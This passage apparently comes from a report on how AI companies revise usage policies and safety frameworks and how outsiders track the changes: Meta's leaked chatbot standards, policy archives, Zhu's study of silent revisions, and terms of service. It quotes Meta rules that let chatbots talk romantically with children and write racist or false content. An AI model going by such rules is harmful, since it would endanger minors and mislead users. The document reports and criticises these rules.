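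The standards allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to compliment a child's looks, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They banned hate speech, but an exception let the assistant write a paragraph arguing that Black people are "dumber than white people".

Another passage allowed Meta's assistant to write false content if it stated that the content was untrue. The example was an article claiming that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection. As with the Kamala Harris parody, the disclaimer may be lost when somebody shares the article.

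Under Meta's document, a disclaimer could remedy a false statement but not a sexualised image of a real person, the same distinction the Oversight Board had made in 2024. Meta's assistant had to refuse a request for a nude Taylor Swift. If asked for a topless picture in which she covered herself with her hands, it could instead show her holding an enormous fish.

After Reuters sent questions in August, Meta removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and roleplay romantically with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit content that sexualises children, and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the approval from so many departments, although senior staff may not have read every example in such a long document. Stone said that Meta had not revised other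 passages that Reuters had flagged. Meta declined to share the updated version, so outsiders know more about the withdrawn rules than about their replacements.

In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), US Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, demanded every draft, marked-up copy and final version of the standards by 19 September. He also asked who had approved the rules and how long they had been in effect, questions that a public version history would answer. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, cited the Reuters report in his *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*. He had already written to Mark Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023.

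Internal documents can also show where a definition fails in ways that outsiders could not test. *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, on the Pulitzer Prizes' website, reprints the pair's prize-winning articles on Meta, which include an example. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at the country's users, such as advertisements for fake concert tickets. Meta's staff found that only 23% of them broke its rules, and an internal presentation described the rest as breaking "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. In 2024 it began charging higher advertising rates to suspected fraudsters who fell below that threshold. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive.

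One reason to keep such documents private is that a scammer who knew every threshold could stay just below it. That reason is weaker for chatbots' answers, because users see the results anyway. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, understood why Meta kept its standards confidential but thought such documents were among the best guides to how these systems are likely to behave. Evelyn Douek, who teaches law at Stanford, told Reuters that producing troubling material is different from letting a user post it. That difference gives the public a stronger claim to see a company's rules on what its own model may write than its rules on moderating users' posts.

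### How outsiders find changes

The simplest way to notice a policy change is to compare an old copy of the page with the current one. Old copies come from several sources, each with gaps.

Companies keep some records of their policy changes. Anthropic's September 2023 policy is still online, marked as replaced by a newer version. Meta's page on adult sexual exploitation has a change log, where readers can see that Meta narrowed its rule on intimate imagery by a single word. OpenAI's log goes back to February 2021, when the company "clarified" a ban on tools that generate tweets and Instagram posts. But companies decide what goes into their logs. OpenAI's has no entry for March 2023, when the company made its campaigning rule more specific, though the 15 February entry may have been meant to cover that change.

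Public archives fill some of the gaps. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, saves copies of web pages, but not of every page every day. Its copies can therefore show that a policy's wording changed between two dates without showing the exact day.

Open Terms Archive is more systematic. According to the project, contributors specify each document's address and the part of the page that holds the text, and its robots then download the documents several times a day and record any differences. Its *GenAI EU* collection, hosted in Bremen, has followed 56 documents from 12 AI services since 11 November 2025, checking them twice a day. An earlier volunteer collection, *Generative AI Contrib*, followed 48 services from September 2023 until December 2025, so the project now tracks fewer AI services. Open Terms Archive's *Collections* lists a further 25 social media services in the Platform Governance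 Archive, which researchers at the University of Bremen maintain.

Companies spread their rules across several documents, averaging nearly five per service in the GenAI EU collection. A robot collects only the pages it has been set to track, and a website redesign can stop it from finding the text.

Software can find every difference between two texts but is poor at judging which ones matter. ConductAtlas flagged two modified sentences in OpenAI's usage policy between 29 June and 26 July 2026, but the only change was from straight to curly apostrophes. In March 2026 it logged a change to Anthropic's policy that was only the removal of a redundant title. It correctly classified both changes as cosmetic. The swap of "decisions" for "actions" in OpenAI's rule would also be a tiny difference in a software comparison, but it changed what some businesses may do.

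Somebody therefore has to read the differences. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs changes to AI companies' safety policies, along with alleged violations, on a dashboard called Watchtower. Its staff explain why they think an edit matters, which makes the log more useful than the raw text but dependent on their judgement. Reporters do the same for the clauses they care about. If nobody is following a clause, it can change unnoticed even when archives hold both versions.

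### How much companies' own summaries leave out

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how fully AI developers describe their revisions to safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will handle the most dangerous capabilities. Unlike usage policies, these frameworks bind the company rather than its users.

Zhu tracked individual commitments across the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks. For every material change, Zhu asked whether a reader of the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. An account could announce the change, identify it only partly (for example, by naming a group of commitments but not the direction of the change), or omit it.

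Eight revisions came with an account of what had changed, and they contained 392 material changes. Companies announced 140 of these, partly identified 134 and left out 118. The silent revision rate is 64% ((118 + 134) / 392) if partly identified changes count as silent, and 30% (118 / 392) if they do not. Both figures are defensible. They differ because companies described about a third of the changes too vaguely for a reader to know what happened.

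Meta stated plainly that it had changed its response to a high risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve, a change it described as "adjusting the update cadence". Google DeepMind reported that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities, but it had removed the only number from one of them, an example of AI progress at twice the earlier rate.

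On the stricter count, 70% of changes that weakened a commitment were silent, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened one. On the looser count, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore about as likely to mention that an area had changed whether the commitment had become weaker or stronger, but they were less likely to make the direction clear when it had become weaker. Zhu does not infer intent to conceal, since staff who write summaries may be keener to describe what they have added.

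Zhu was the only person who coded the changes, and the independent checks came from versions of Claude, which is made by one of the companies under study. When judging whether a change was announced, two of those versions agreed with Zhu less often than the usual standard for such research requires. Most disagreements were between "announced" and "partly announced", so the 30% figure is probably more reliable than the 64%.

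Zhu's method can still be applied to usage policies. It counts removing an item from a list introduced by "including" as a material change, because the list determines what a rule covers. OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" was in such a list, and the word "clearer" would not have identified its removal even on the looser count.

The best remedy in Zhu's data is a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every insertion and deletion. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven framework revisions, but not for the largest, in which 58 of 86 material changes were silent on the stricter count. A redline gives a one-word change that alters the meaning no more prominence than a corrected comma, but it lets readers test a company's description of its own changes, as the marked-up comparison in X's California filing did.

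Version numbers don't reliably show when a policy has changed, either. Zhu found nine cases in which a company changed a framework's text but kept the same address or label, and two of these changes were material.

California now requires large developers to publish a modified safety framework with a justification within 30 days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for its signatories to provide a changelog that states how and why a framework changed. Neither requires a list of every change. Zhu proposes requiring one that also gives the direction of each change. The existing rules cover only safety frameworks, so they would not have required OpenAI to explain its military edit.

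### What users agree to when they accept the terms

Users usually agree in advance that the rules may change. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, read the terms of six AI services (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat) as they stood on 6 November 2025. All six let the company change its terms at any time, giving users 30 days to accept the new version or leave. They also let the company change the service itself without notice.

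A company that must give 30 days' notice before it forbids something in its terms can make the model refuse the same request tomorrow, so the notice requirement protects users less than it seems to. EU law lists as potentially unfair any term that lets a seller alter a product unilaterally "without a valid reason". Pandit and colleagues think the AI services' terms may fall into that category, though companies usually justify changes as improvements or security measures, and regulators and courts would decide whether those reasons are valid.

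*Regulatory gray areas* adds that companies update their terms at irregular intervals. This is a particular problem for researchers, because a project that complies when it starts can break the rules before it finishes. The paper's general claim that terms become stricter over time does not fit political content, where Anthropic has loosened its rules on campaigning twice since 2024.

*The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), a study of six services for romantic conversations with AI, found that all six dated their privacy policies and five dated their terms of service. Two Chinese services, Xingye and Zhumengdao, promised to notify users of major changes, usually by a message or banner in the app. Several of the six treated continued use as consent to the new terms.

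Grok was the only one of the six that let users read earlier versions of its terms, but it also promised the least notice of changes. Under those terms, a new "Effective Date" at the top of the document was sufficient notice for users worldwide, so they had to check the page to learn whether the rules had changed. OpenAI offers a form for people who want to hear about changes to its usage policies.
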